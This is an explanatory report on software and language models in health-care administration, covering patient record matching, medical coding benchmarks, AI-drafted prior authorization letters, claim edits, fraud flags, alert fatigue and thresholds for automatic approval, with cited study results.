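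A person reviews the middle band because the fields the software compared can't show whether those records match at the chosen error rates. A clerk can look at a scanned driving license or phone the patient. But clerks also make mistakes. In the Indiana study, pairs of reviewers disagreed on 3.9% of the record pairs that blocking had selected and 13.2% of the harder ones it had not selected.

### How often matching goes wrong

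The United States has no national patient number, and Congress has long prohibited funding for one. The country also has no agreed way to measure how well patients are matched to their records. The U.S. Senate's *MATCH IT Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Warner's office (2026) announced in August, would require a standard definition of the match rate. The bill includes an estimate, already quoted by Pew Charitable Trusts in 2018, that a facility may match as few as 80% of patients to all their records. Pew also reported match rates as low as 50% between organizations.

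Figures for duplicates vary just as much. Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, cite a range of 5% to 10% of hospital records, but it comes from a 2009 survey. Pew quotes a figure of 18% from a 2018 market-research survey. Rates that a health authority tracks over time give a better idea of what is achievable. Mutemaringa, Heekes and colleagues (2022), in *Record linkage for Routinely Collected Health Data*, report that duplicates in the patient index of South Africa's Western Cape fell from 16.8% in December 2015 to 9.6% in October 2020.

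The Indiana study compared software with human judgments on 30,000 pairs of records. Ordinary probabilistic matching found 64% of the true matches. A second program, which also used credit-bureau and government records of people's past names and addresses, found 94%. More than 99.9% of each program's links were correct. Even so, at the estimated error rate, about 64,000 of the second program's 159 million links would join records of two different people, though the margin of error is wide enough that the true number could be close to zero.

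Matching was less accurate on other data. Barboi and colleagues tested Fellegi-Sunter matching on 62,000 hand-reviewed pairs from four Indiana sources. It found between 70% and 97% of true matches, depending on age group, and in comparisons by sex, as few as 80% of its links were correct. It did worse on newborn screening records than on general hospital records. Accuracy also varied by race, but the paper reports the lowest share of matches found in any racial group as 85% in the abstract and 58% in the results. Matching tended to be worse for groups with more missing or conflicting data, so an average can hide poor matching for the patients whose records are already the least complete.

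Some apparent linkage errors come from the reference data used to check the matches. *Comparing record linkage software programs and algorithms using real-world data* examined 30,536 pairs of records that agreed on name, birth date and gender. In 809 of them the hospital record numbers didn't match, but a manual check of 86 suggested that the paired records probably belonged to the same people, with a different, missing or mistyped number.

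The cost to patients is uncertain. The Senate bill attributes 35% of all denied claims to inaccurate identification. Pew cites a similar figure of one third from the 2018 market-research survey, so the number may be based on respondents' estimates rather than a count of claims.

### Removing duplicates

After linking two records, the software can leave both in place and show them together, or merge them into one. Merging requires a rule for every conflict. The newer address is usually correct. But a newer record may omit an allergy that the older one lists, so it is safer to keep every allergy from both.

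Documents need as much care as patient records. If the clinic faxes the same therapy note twice, deleting one copy loses nothing. But therapists often copy last week's text into this week's note and change only the date and a pain score. Software that removes near-identical documents could reduce the record of six weeks of therapy to one visit, and the record would no longer show the four weeks of treatment that a policy requires before it covers the injection.

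### Extracting facts from documents

Software gets the facts out of a scanned letter by turning the image into text, finding the relevant passage, and filling in a form with entries such as "physical therapy: six weeks." Language models do this far better than older software, which needed separate rules for each layout.

In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) built a system that extracts facts about severity, treatment and cost from injury claims. Two clinicians reviewed the results, which averaged at least 4 out of 5 in every category. This was a fairly easy test, since the claims were synthetic and language models had written the documents, whereas real files contain bad scans and contradictory notes.

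The system's safeguards are worth copying. It restricts many answers to a fixed list, requires the model to cite evidence from the documents for each answer, and attaches a confidence score. It is also meant to answer "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient. However, the published list of allowed values includes "unknown" for only three of its 36 variables, and none of those three were among the 14 that the clinicians checked. If a model's only options are "minor", "moderate", "major" and "catastrophic", it will return one of them even if the file doesn't describe the injury. Lieberthal and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't stop every coherent but wrong answer.

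Results on real notes depend on how narrow the task is. *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation*, a study of German urologists' notes, found that small models without special training chose the right tumor diagnosis code more than 85% of the time. According to the study, that accuracy is still too low for most uses, and coding for billing is a different task because the hospital looks for the combination of codes that brings the highest payment.

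### Turning notes into billing codes

Coders choose from roughly 72,000 diagnosis codes and 10,000 procedure codes. Researchers usually score coding software by F1, which combines the share of the software's codes that are correct with the share of all correct codes that it finds. A perfect score is 1, which human coders don't reach either. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) puts their median accuracy near 80% in some settings.

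In earlier tests, language models commonly had exact-match rates of 30% to 45% and often produced codes that don't exist. Developers have largely solved the problem of nonexistent codes by letting the software submit only codes it has looked up, but choosing the right code is still difficult. The recent results below come from tests that used different notes and scoring methods, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

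| Study | System | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yock and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, fixed sequence of steps | 0.56 on rare diagnoses, 0.61 on common ones, at most 0.03 on injuries and their causes |
| Yock and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, free to choose its own searches | 0.35 on rare diagnoses, 0.58 on common ones, 0.28 to 0.36 on injuries and their causes |
| Ghaffari and colleagues | GPT-5 with lessons from past errors | 0.41 on diagnoses, 0.15 on procedures |
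| Dai and colleagues | BioMistral, trained on one hospital's records | 0.78 at that hospital, 0.64 at another |
| South Australian report | CODEXA, trained on local records | 0.71 overall, 0.58 on complex acute cases |

*Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains the poor results on injuries. A broken wrist needs a code for the fracture, but the guidelines may also call for codes for the fall and the place where it happened. The models mostly missed these additional codes because they never searched for them. With other codes, the models had trouble choosing. They looked up tens of thousands of candidates and submitted under 4% of them, and about 36% to 56% of the submitted codes were correct.

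The system in *LearnActCoder* (Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues, 2026) was weakest on procedure codes, which determine much of what a clinic earns. But some of its mismatches with the bills may not be errors. In about a quarter of them, the software that sorted the mismatches detected no apparent support in the note for the billed code. The coder may have seen another document, or the bill may have been wrong.

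AI tools score higher on easier coding tasks. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, a Brazilian benchmark, 28 of 33 models scored above 0.8 when a search engine had already found candidate codes for a short clinical phrase. *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network*, the report on CODEXA, shows the same pattern in one hospital network, where routine dialysis visits raise the overall score well above the score for complex cases.

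The best evidence from daily work comes from a 13-week randomized trial in Taiwan, which Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*. Ten certified coders handled 10,688 discharge summaries, some by hand and some with one of three AI models. Coding was faster with every model, and they report that accuracy did not fall. But better suggestions did not always save more time. The model that saved the most time scored 0.53 on the trial's records, while BioMistral scored 0.75 or more and saved less. Even a model that scored 0.22 saved time. A hospital that measures only speed could therefore choose a tool whose suggestions are mostly wrong.

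All these scores rest on the assumption that each note has one correct set of codes. Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, tested that assumption by comparing two teams that had coded the same 110 visits. The teams agreed on 73% of the codes. After auditors removed the codes they couldn't defend, agreement rose only to 77%. In one case, the teams shared no codes and only one recorded the patient's quadriplegia, yet an auditor found all the codes defensible.

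Shing and colleagues call the remaining difference "style". They described the coding in each data source on ten scales, such as how many secondary conditions coders include, and gave the description to a model. This raised the model's F1 for diagnoses from 0.29 to 0.55 on one set of outpatient notes, without any training, but did not help with inpatient records. Much of the apparent inaccuracy in outpatient coding seems to be a difference in policy, and whoever configures the software sets that policy.

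### Filling gaps in a request

Authorization requests often lack facts recorded elsewhere, such as a billing code in the order or the date of the last injection in the claims history. Software can fetch these facts and record where it found them. A language model asked to write the whole request may leave them out or fill them in without looking them up.

Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, tested this with 45 invented patients in five specialties. They gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each patient's diagnosis, proposed treatment and history, but not the insurer's criteria, and asked for a letter ready to send. The 135 letters did very well on a 12-point scale that mainly covered their clinical content and argument. Every model averaged above 97%. The administrative content was much weaker:

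| Letters that included | GPT-4o (of 45) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (of 45) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (of 45) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A billing code for the treatment | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| The length of authorization requested | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| The place of service | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| A follow-up plan | 3 | 12 | 4 |

Of the 45 letters GPT-4o wrote, 42 offered the insurer a conversation with the doctor, but none included a billing code. An insurer's system may need that code to route the request, so even a persuasive letter could stall before anyone reads it.

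The letters that included a billing code may not be much safer. The prompt supplied a diagnosis code but apparently no billing code, so the models must have produced one themselves. Awan and Raza checked whether a code was present, but not whether it was correct. They recommend taking details such as billing codes and the place of service from the clinic's own systems, which already hold them.

The high clinical scores also call for some caution. Awan and Raza corrected 62 scores by hand, all of them upward, and did not search systematically for scores that were too high. They found no invented clinical facts but checked only five letters in detail. The models also worked from a complete history. With a real chart that lacks the dates of therapy, a model might be more likely to invent details. Nobody sent the letters to an insurer, so the study can't show whether better letters win more approvals.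 Newer models may well include more of the missing items, but someone would still have to provide the clinic's billing code and place of service.

### Where cleaning becomes deciding

Merging two patients' records can lead an insurer to deny treatment for a specific but mistaken reason. If software combines the records of twin sisters, the insurer may refuse one sister an injection because the other had one last month. The combined claims history supports the refusal, and the reviewer has no reason to suspect that it belongs to two people.

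Deleting a diagnosis can be risky because the same entry can be wrong on a bill and right in a chart. Dai and colleagues note that coders should include a past condition only if it affected the current stay, and that software relying on the medical history may overbill. Leaving an old condition off the claim is often correct. But if software also removes "lumbar radiculopathy" from the chart because nobody has billed for it in a year, the patient's next injection request may not meet a policy that requires nerve pain.

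Software can also decide a case by filling in a missing value. Suppose the field for weeks of treatment is empty. If the software enters zero, the record will show that the patient had no treatment, when in fact nobody knows, and the request won't qualify. If it enters six because most patients have six weeks, the insurer may approve the injection based on treatment that nobody recorded. The field should stay empty until someone finds the answer.

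Downcoding changes a billed code to one that pays less. Office visits have several levels, with higher payment for more complex visits. Suppose a clinic bills a level 4 visit for the patient with back pain. The insurer's software compares the level with the diagnosis on the claim and lowers the payment to level 3, on the assumption that back pain rarely needs so much work. It can do this without the doctor's note, which might show that the patient also had new weakness in one leg. The clinic may learn of the change only from a smaller amount on the remittance advice, and must then decide whether the difference is worth an appeal.

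The insurer would call this correcting an error, and sometimes it is, since clinics have reasons to code high just as insurers have reasons to code low. But many visits have more than one defensible level. One of the scales that Shing and colleagues use runs from "lowest defensible" to "highest supportable", and in the two datasets where the researchers could measure this, coders averaged close to the middle. An insurer that sets its software to the lowest defensible level would pay less on every borderline visit without making a factual mistake.

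Automatic downcoding counts as deciding, because the lower payment takes effect unless someone objects. The clinic bears the immediate loss, and a patient who pays a percentage of the price may even owe less. That may be why downcoding gets less attention than denied care, although some states now regulate it.

### Keeping changes traceable and reversible

Software should keep the original value and add any correction beside it. The Indiana network treats whole records similarly, storing a separate identity for each patient at each institution even when matching software has linked those identities. If a link is wrong, staff can remove it and both records are intact. If the records had been fully merged, staff would have to work out which patient each note belonged to, including notes doctors added after the merge.

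Each change also needs a log entry with the old value, the new value, the time, the person or software version that made the change, and the source. For the therapy field, the entry might record a change from blank to six weeks and cite page 31 of the clinic's discharge note and the note's date, so that a reader can tell which episode of back pain the therapy was for. The log should also list the requests and claims that used the value, so that when the hospital corrects a mistake, it can find out whose care the mistake affected.

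Restoring the old value is only part of reversing a change. The insurer may already have a copy of the wrong record, and correcting the hospital's version doesn't reopen a denial. Someone has to send the correction and ask for a new review.

Finally, a person should approve any change that affects payment or coverage before it takes effect. To find these changes, software can run the eligibility, authorization and pricing rules with both the old value and the new one. If the results are the same, as they would be for "Avenue" and "AVE", the software can apply the change without review. If they differ, a person compares the proposed value with its source. A corrected postcode would not need review in most plans, but it would in a plan that covers only certain counties.

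This test misses later effects. Deleting a diagnosis that makes no difference today may cause a request to be denied next year, so a person should review every deletion, whatever the test finds. A person should also review merges of two patients' records, preferably with a second reviewer for the difficult ones, given how often the Indiana reviewers disagreed.

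## Flagging errors in claims and records

Software can often find a likely error that it can't safely correct, because the right value depends on what the doctor did. It can flag the entry and leave the correction to a person. Flags come from fixed rules, statistics on how providers bill, or language models that compare the claim with the doctor's note.

### Fixed edits

Billers call an automatic check on a claim an "edit." The best-known edits in the United States belong to the National Correct Coding Initiative, which CMS runs for Medicare and Medicaid. These edits use only information on the claim, such as the procedure codes, the date and the number of units billed, and CMS says they don't use the diagnosis codes.

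A code-pair edit lists two codes that a provider should not bill for the same patient on the same day. If both appear, Medicare can pay for the first but denies the second. CMS (2026) gives the example of vaginal and total abdominal hysterectomies, which exclude each other. For some pairs, but not all, Medicare pays for both if the provider adds a modifier, a short suffix showing, for instance, that the two procedures were on different parts of the body.

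A unit limit caps how many units of one code a provider can bill for one patient in a day. Some limits are absolute because the code's wording rules out a higher number. For example, a patient can't have two "initial days" on a ventilator on the same date. Other limits come from clinical benchmarks, and Medicare's contractors may pay for more units if the records show the patient needed them.

CMS's *Medicare National Correct Coding Initiative Correspondence Language Manual* (2026) explains why software may refuse payment under these edits: coding is separate from medical review, and "no further clinical judgment is needed to deny a claim". CMS's *Update to Several Sections of the Internet-Only Manual* (2026) calls the unit limits "auto-deny edits". Medicare therefore uses the edits to decide claims rather than to flag them. The reasoning is sound for a claim that bills two initial days on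 a ventilator. It is weaker for the benchmark limits, because someone has to judge whether the patient needed the extra units, and that usually happens only after the provider appeals.

Patients have some protection, because providers can't bill them for units that Medicare denies under a unit limit. The average denial is also small. In 2025, automated edits against improper payment and fraud denied nearly 1.2 million items or services worth just over $200 million, or about $170 each, according to CMS's *Crushing Fraud*.

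Fixed edits go out of date quickly. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *April 2026 NCCI edit files now available* (2026) reports that the April update added more than 3,750 code pairs and deleted more than 4,800. An office still using the March file would flag thousands of pairs that Medicare has removed from its edits. Edits also can't detect a false claim with correct codes, such as a bill for an injection that nobody gave.

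### Statistical outliers

Outlier detection identifies unusual billing across many claims. GAO's *CMS’s Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, describes the models that CMS and its fraud contractors run on both paid and unpaid claims. Some detect a sudden jump in one service or compare a provider with others in the same specialty or area. Others measure how far patients live from the provider or map which providers refer patients to each other. The models usually produce a lead or a risk score for a provider and generally don't assess whether any single claim is false.

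Suppose a pain clinic bills for 300 spinal injections in a month, while similar clinics bill for about 80. The clinic may be inventing visits, or the only other pain clinic in the county may have closed, and the claims data would look the same either way. The contractors told GAO that doctors and coders help them build the models so that expected changes, such as a rise in treatment during a seasonal illness, don't look like fraud. Missed overbilling is harder to fix than false alarms. A provider who adds one false visit a day may never stand out from its peers, and if a whole specialty overbills, the comparison makes overbilling look normal.

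### Comparing the claim with the note

A language model can check whether the doctor's note describes the service on the bill, which edits and outlier models can't do. It takes the note, the claimed item and the coding rule, and returns a verdict such as "supported", "contradicted" or "missing information".

In *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026) built a checker of this kind around an invented catalog modeled on the German fee schedule. Fixed rules check whether each code exists on the treatment date, whether the quantity is within the limit and whether any two codes exclude each other. The language model judges only whether the note supports the item. A verdict of "supported" or "contradicted" must include a word-for-word quotation from the note. The software discards the verdict if the quotation isn't in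 the note, and an item without a valid verdict can't pass.

They tested four fairly small models on 36 short invented cases, 27 of which should not pass. For comparison, they gave each model the whole catalog and asked it to do all the checks itself.

| Model | Correct outcomes, rules plus model (of 36) | Correct outcomes, model alone (of 36) | Wrongly passed, rules plus model (of 27) | Wrongly passed, model alone (of 27) |
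| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

MedGemma clearly did better when the work was divided, but two of the other models became less accurate overall. One case shows why the fixed rules are useful. The claim contained the code "I1", apparently a slip for I01, a blood draw. Qwen3 14B, working alone, marked the item as having no applicable rule but still passed the whole claim. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), a project in which small models often failed to produce usable billing codes, describes the mismatch as asking "a probabilistic model to solve a deterministic bureaucratic problem."

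Telling the models exactly what a note must contain for each code helped more consistently. Together, the four models correctly identified missing information 44 times out of 56 with these requirements and 29 times without them.

The quotation rule blocked 21 verdicts, 19 of which were correct. For example, one note contained an explicit statement that an examination had not taken place. Gemma returned the correct verdict but no quotation, so the case was marked "not evaluable". The rule also requires only that the quoted text appear in the note, not that it be relevant, so even a single matching letter is enough.

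Hölter and colleagues ran each model only once, on cases drafted by another language model, so the table can't be used to rank the models or predict results on real charts. Larger models may well do better. But even a model that made no reading errors could use only what the doctor wrote down. If a note doesn't mention the second injection, it may not have been given, or the doctor may have been in a hurry and not recorded it.

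### Why most flags can be wrong

How often a flag is right depends on how common errors are, as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose an insurer receives a million claims, 2% of which are wrong. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of wrong claims) and a specificity of 95% (it leaves 95% of correct claims unflagged). It flags 18,000 of the 20,000 wrong claims, but also 49,000 of the 980,000 correct ones, so only about 27% of its flags are right.

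| | 95% specificity | 99% specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong claims flagged | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Correct claims flagged | 49,000 | 9,800 |
| All flags | 67,000 | 27,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 65% |

An insurer that refused every flagged claim without review would refuse 49,000 correct claims to stop 18,000 wrong ones. Even with 99% specificity, about one refusal in three would be a mistake. Better sensitivity hardly helps, since even if the first detector caught every wrong claim, only 29% of its flags would be right.

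The flags are still useful for deciding which claims to check. A flagged claim is about 13 times as likely to be wrong as one picked at random, and a clerk who checks 67,000 flagged claims will find most of the errors in the million claims.

Insurers usually run many checks at once, and the false alarms add up. With ten independent checks, each with 99% specificity, nearly 10% of correct claims get at least one flag. Flags also become less reliable when clinics correct more errors before sending their claims. If clinics corrected three quarters of their errors first, only 0.5% of the claims reaching the insurer would be wrong, and the first detector's flags would be right about 8% of the time.

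For the same reason, a tool's accuracy in a test is a poor guide to its accuracy in use. Three quarters of the cases in the German test should not have passed, so even a flag placed at random was likely to be right.

### One flag, two paths

Suppose a patient has steroid injections in both knees on the same day, and the biller enters two units, with modifiers for left and right. The care was fine, but for many procedures done on both sides of the body, Medicare requires one unit with modifier 50, which means "both sides". A rule detects that the claim doesn't match this requirement.

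In the first version, the clinic's own software shows the flag before the claim goes out. The biller opens the note and accepts the correction if the doctor injected both knees. If the note mentions only one knee, the biller removes the other from the claim, and the clinic avoids overcharging. If the biller ignores the flag, the claim goes out unchanged.

In the second version, the payer applies the same rule after receiving the claim. CMS tells its contractors to deny such claims for incorrect coding, although the contractors may reopen a claim or let the provider resubmit it. The clinic finds a reason code on its remittance advice, and someone has to work out what the code means and fix the claim. If nobody does, the clinic isn't paid for two injections it gave.

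The rule is equally accurate in both versions. In the first, the flag is assistive because the claim stays unchanged unless the biller acts, and the biller has the note at hand and can disagree with a click. In the second, the rule decides, because the clinic isn't paid unless someone intervenes. Holding the claim is milder than refusing it, but the clinic still goes unpaid until someone acts.

This difference matters more to the patient when the flag concerns an authorization request. The doctor's office can look up missing therapy dates in an afternoon, but if the insurer refuses the request because of the flag, the patient goes without the injection.

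As with the duplicate X-rays, a setting can turn the clinic's own flag into a decision. If the office holds a flagged claim and nobody clears the flag before the insurer's filing deadline, the clinic loses the payment.

### When the flag suggests fraud

Fraud detection starts out assistive. When a model gives a provider a high risk score, a contractor decides whether to pursue the lead. Investigators may then interview patients, visit the premises and read the records. CMS officials told GAO that their agency has no authority to deny an individual claim based on analytics alone. The private insurers GAO interviewed also said they use analytics to find leads, not to deny claims immediately.

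Physicians Practice (2026) describes a case where this worked well. Investigators found that a laboratory had collected $4.5 million from Medicaid in 2025 for repeat genetic tests on 520 patients, though a patient needs the test only once in a lifetime. The billing pattern led investigators to review the medical records, and the falsified documents they found there proved wrongdoing.

CMS can suspend a provider's payments while it investigates, if it has a credible allegation of fraud. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lists "claims data mining" as a possible source of such an allegation, provided that the allegation shows signs of reliability. In its standard letter, CMS says it gave no warning because a warning would put more money at risk. The provider can send a rebuttal but can't appeal the decision that follows, according to FindLaw's *Time limits for, and notification of, administrative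 determination*. Under the 2011 text of the Code of Federal Regulations, the usual 180-day limit on suspensions doesn't apply to fraud cases.

A person decides whether to suspend payments, so the model isn't deciding alone. After a suspension, though, the provider goes unpaid by default, even for correct claims. A small clinic that depends on Medicare payments might have to turn patients away before anyone establishes whether it did anything wrong.

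The argument for acting early is strong in some cases. In 2023 and 2024, a group of 15 suppliers allegedly billed Medicare for more than $4 billion in urinary catheters that patients never received. CMS reports that suspensions prevented over 99% of the payments. Schemes like this depend on billing a huge amount quickly and then disappearing, so a flag that lapsed after 30 days would not stop them.

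Software can also act automatically after a human decision. Once CMS has acted against a provider, software can deny all of that provider's claims for a particular service. It can also deny claims when a provider under review doesn't send records in time. GAO counts 26,819 providers subject to such automatic denials in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, some of them more than once, compared with 1,160 payment suspensions. CMS (2026) announced in August that it uses AI findings to flag claims for review and, "when appropriate", to hold, reject or deny them before payment. It didn't explain who decides when that is appropriate.

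Nobody can calculate in advance how often fraud flags are right because, according to GAO, there is no reliable estimate of how much fraud Medicare contains. Investigation outcomes give only a rough idea. CMS reports that it investigated 600 laboratories and suspended payments 185 times (about 31%). In 2025, it investigated 7,701 providers of all kinds and imposed 537 suspensions (about 7%). Neither percentage is an accuracy rate, since a suspension doesn't prove fraud and some leads come from tips.

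The way CMS judges its models has a similar weakness. The agency tracks the leads from each model and the actions that follow, and uses these data to decide which models to update or retire. A model whose leads often end in suspension will look successful unless someone also counts the providers who were later cleared.

### Alert fatigue

If three out of four flags are wrong, a biller will soon start dismissing them without looking. Most research on this habit concerns warnings to doctors and nurses, not billing flags, but the problem is much the same. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90% and describes how overriding becomes automatic, so clinicians also miss important warnings.

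*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large hospital where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review found 92% of them insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%. Even if it removed only insignificant alerts, about two thirds of the remaining 12 per admission would still have been insignificant.

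High override rates don't always mean that people have stopped paying attention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, notes that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because the patient is a known exception. Two studies of individual alerts support this.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes affect how they break down common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of the warnings overall, 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine. The patient's prescription history seems to explain much of the variation. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had an earlier prescription for such a painkiller on record, but only 4% of the rest. They may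 have known that the patient tolerated the drug, though a past prescription doesn't prove that the next one is safe.

The other, *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243 and had to choose a reason each time. In 650 of those cases, they planned to measure the blood pressure again, check the chart or talk to the patient. Few of the reasons suggest that the doctor thought the alert was wrong, though the 60% override rate alone would have made the alert look like a failure.

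Some alerts are annoying because they reach the wrong person or come too early. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify a patient's home medications that appears when a physician opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it. The rule works as written, but the reminder is of no use to the physician. A billing flag about a missing therapy date would fail the same way if it went to a coder without access to the therapy notes.

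Proposed remedies include ranking alerts by severity, asking for a reason when someone overrides a serious one, and using machine learning to suppress alerts that a particular person always ignores. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, each has proved feasible only in single-site studies. The last remedy seems risky for billing, because a careless biller would gradually stop receiving flags.

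### Trials of AI checkers

Language models are already used in live billing. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes ProFees, a system for coding office visits that Oracle Health has put into production. Trials on medical records, however, are more informative about finding errors.

*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested models on 91 prescribing errors that researchers had written into 40 patient cases. A pharmacist working with the model got the best results. The pair found 61% of the errors, and 57% of the errors they reported were real. For errors that could do serious harm, they were 1.5 times as accurate as a pharmacist alone. But these cases contained far more errors than ordinary prescriptions do, so the share of correct warnings would probably be lower on a real ward.

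The largest of these studies, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluated a tool that commented on clinicians' notes during routine care in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics between July and September 2024. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 visits. The tool's advice followed local guidelines in 99% of them, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. In 118 visits (8.0%), the final note fully resolved a risk present in the first draft.

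The tool also gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those the advice ended up in the final note. Clinicians ignored much of the tool's advice but accepted it in more than half of the visits where it was harmful. The study had no comparison group, and it can't show whether patients ended up healthier. It does show that a checker can add errors to a record as well as remove them, so how it presents a correction matters.

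### What a good flag contains

A good flag gives the person who receives it enough information to settle the matter in a minute or so, and does no harm if that person never reads it. For the knee injections, it might look like this:

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Field | Number of units for the knee injection |
| Rule | Medicare's instruction to bill procedures on both sides as one unit with modifier 50, in the version in force on the treatment date |
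| Evidence | The sentence in the note that mentions both knees, with a link to the page |
| Proposed correction | Change two units to one and add modifier 50 |
| Dismissal | One click and a short reason, such as "only one knee treated" or "rule does not apply to this payer" |
| If ignored | The claim goes out unchanged and the flag expires |

Naming the rule behind a flag lets the biller check whether it applies. CMS's correspondence manual is a model for this, with a standard explanation for each type of edit and blanks for the two codes. However, only Medicare's contractors have the tables that link each edit to its explanation, and CMS keeps some of the unit limits secret. An outlier model has no rule to name, so its flag should give the comparison, such as 300 injections against a usual 80, and the period and peer group used.

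Hölter and colleagues' quotation rule is a good start for handling evidence, but a missing quotation must not count against the provider. Their checker treats an item without valid evidence as not evaluable, which is a sensible precaution when a clinic checks its own claims. But an insurer that withheld payment for every "not evaluable" item would be refusing claims because the model had failed to produce a quotation.

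A proposed correction saves time, but the Kenyan results are a reason to show it beside the evidence, so that the biller sees both before accepting the correction. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* used a suitable format, in which each model returned its analysis, the faulty fragment and a revision. The software should propose only corrections it can support.

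The reasons billers give for dismissing flags help to improve the rules. If billers dismiss one flag 200 times a month as "rule does not apply to this payer", someone should fix the rule. The list of reasons should be short, so that dismissing a flag takes little more work than accepting it.

Finally, ignoring a flag should not count against a provider later. If unanswered flags raise a provider's fraud score, the provider may not find out until its payments stop. When an insurer can't let a flag lapse, as with the catheters, a named person should decide to hold the money, state the reason, and set a date on which the hold ends unless someone renews it.

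## Routing requests to approval or to a person

Software can also sort whole authorization requests. In approve-only automation, it either approves a request or sends it to a person, because it is not allowed to deny requests. This design suits prior authorization because insurers approve most requests. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers denied 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 18% in federal marketplace plans.

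### From the chart to a probability

To review a request for a first steroid injection, the software first extracts the relevant facts from the chart, such as pain that travels down one leg and the dates of physical therapy. It compares each fact with the insurer's policy and marks each criterion as met, not met or not found. It then estimates p, the probability that the request meets the criteria, allowing for mistakes in the earlier steps. Dates from the therapy clinic's own records might justify a p of 0.99, and a blurred fax that mentions "six wks PT" without a year only 0.7. If p is above a set threshold, the software approves the request. Otherwise, it sends the request to a nurse or physician.

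The trade site HIT Consultant describes a product of this kind from Optum, which belongs to the same group as UnitedHealthcare. Its AI models turn the provider's documents into structured data. The system can approve requests but leaves every rejection to a person. Early results show a 56% cut in review time, but that figure does not measure whether the approvals were correct.

### Where to set the threshold

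Let r be the cost of a review and L the loss from approving a request that doesn't meet the criteria. A review costs r whatever the outcome. Automatic approval costs nothing if the request qualifies and L if it doesn't, so its expected cost is (1 − p)L. It is the cheaper option when

(1 − p)L < r, which is the same as p > 1 − r/L.

If a review costs $40 and a wrong approval costs $1,000, a request should be approved without review only when the probability that approval is correct is above 1 − 40/1,000 = 0.96. At this threshold, the 4% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $40, the same as the cost of the review. For a $20,000 operation, the threshold rises to 0.998. For a $30 service, the threshold is negative because a review costs more than a wrong approval, so the insurer should drop the requirement.

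The formula assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, so that 96 of every 100 requests with a p of 0.96 really do qualify. Raw model scores often don't have this property. Vergara, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care*, tested a model that either authorizes a Brazilian family doctor's referral to a specialist or asks for more information. Two experienced physicians judged 1,750 referrals as the reference. The published results at four thresholds make it possible to work out roughly how often the model was right in each band of scores:

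| Model's score | Share the experts would also have authorized |
| --- | --- |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 47% |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 45% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 58% |
| Above 0.80 | 77% |

An insurer that treated these scores as the probability that a request qualifies would make far more mistakes than it expected. It can correct the scores by having experts judge a random sample of requests, then replacing each raw score with the share of sampled requests at that score that qualified. After this correction, however, few of this model's referrals would probably score above 0.96.

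The simple formula also assumes that a reviewer would catch the error. If reviewers catch only a share c of the requests that don't qualify, a review prevents less loss and the threshold falls to 1 − r/(cL). The human gatekeepers in the Brazilian study queried only 34% of the referrals that the experts would have queried. Setting c to 0.34 lowers the threshold in the example from 0.96 to 0.88.

The formula also leaves out the patient's wait. If the delay costs the patient the equivalent of $20, a review costs $60 in total and the threshold falls to 0.94. Wrongful refusals by reviewers would lower it further.

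### Why the same sum does not justify automatic denial

The same arithmetic can be applied to denials. If a wrongful denial costs H and p is the probability that a denial would be wrongful, denying a request without review has an expected cost of pH. This is less than the cost of a review, r, when p is below r/H. With H at $1,000, software using this rule would deny every request with a p below 0.04.

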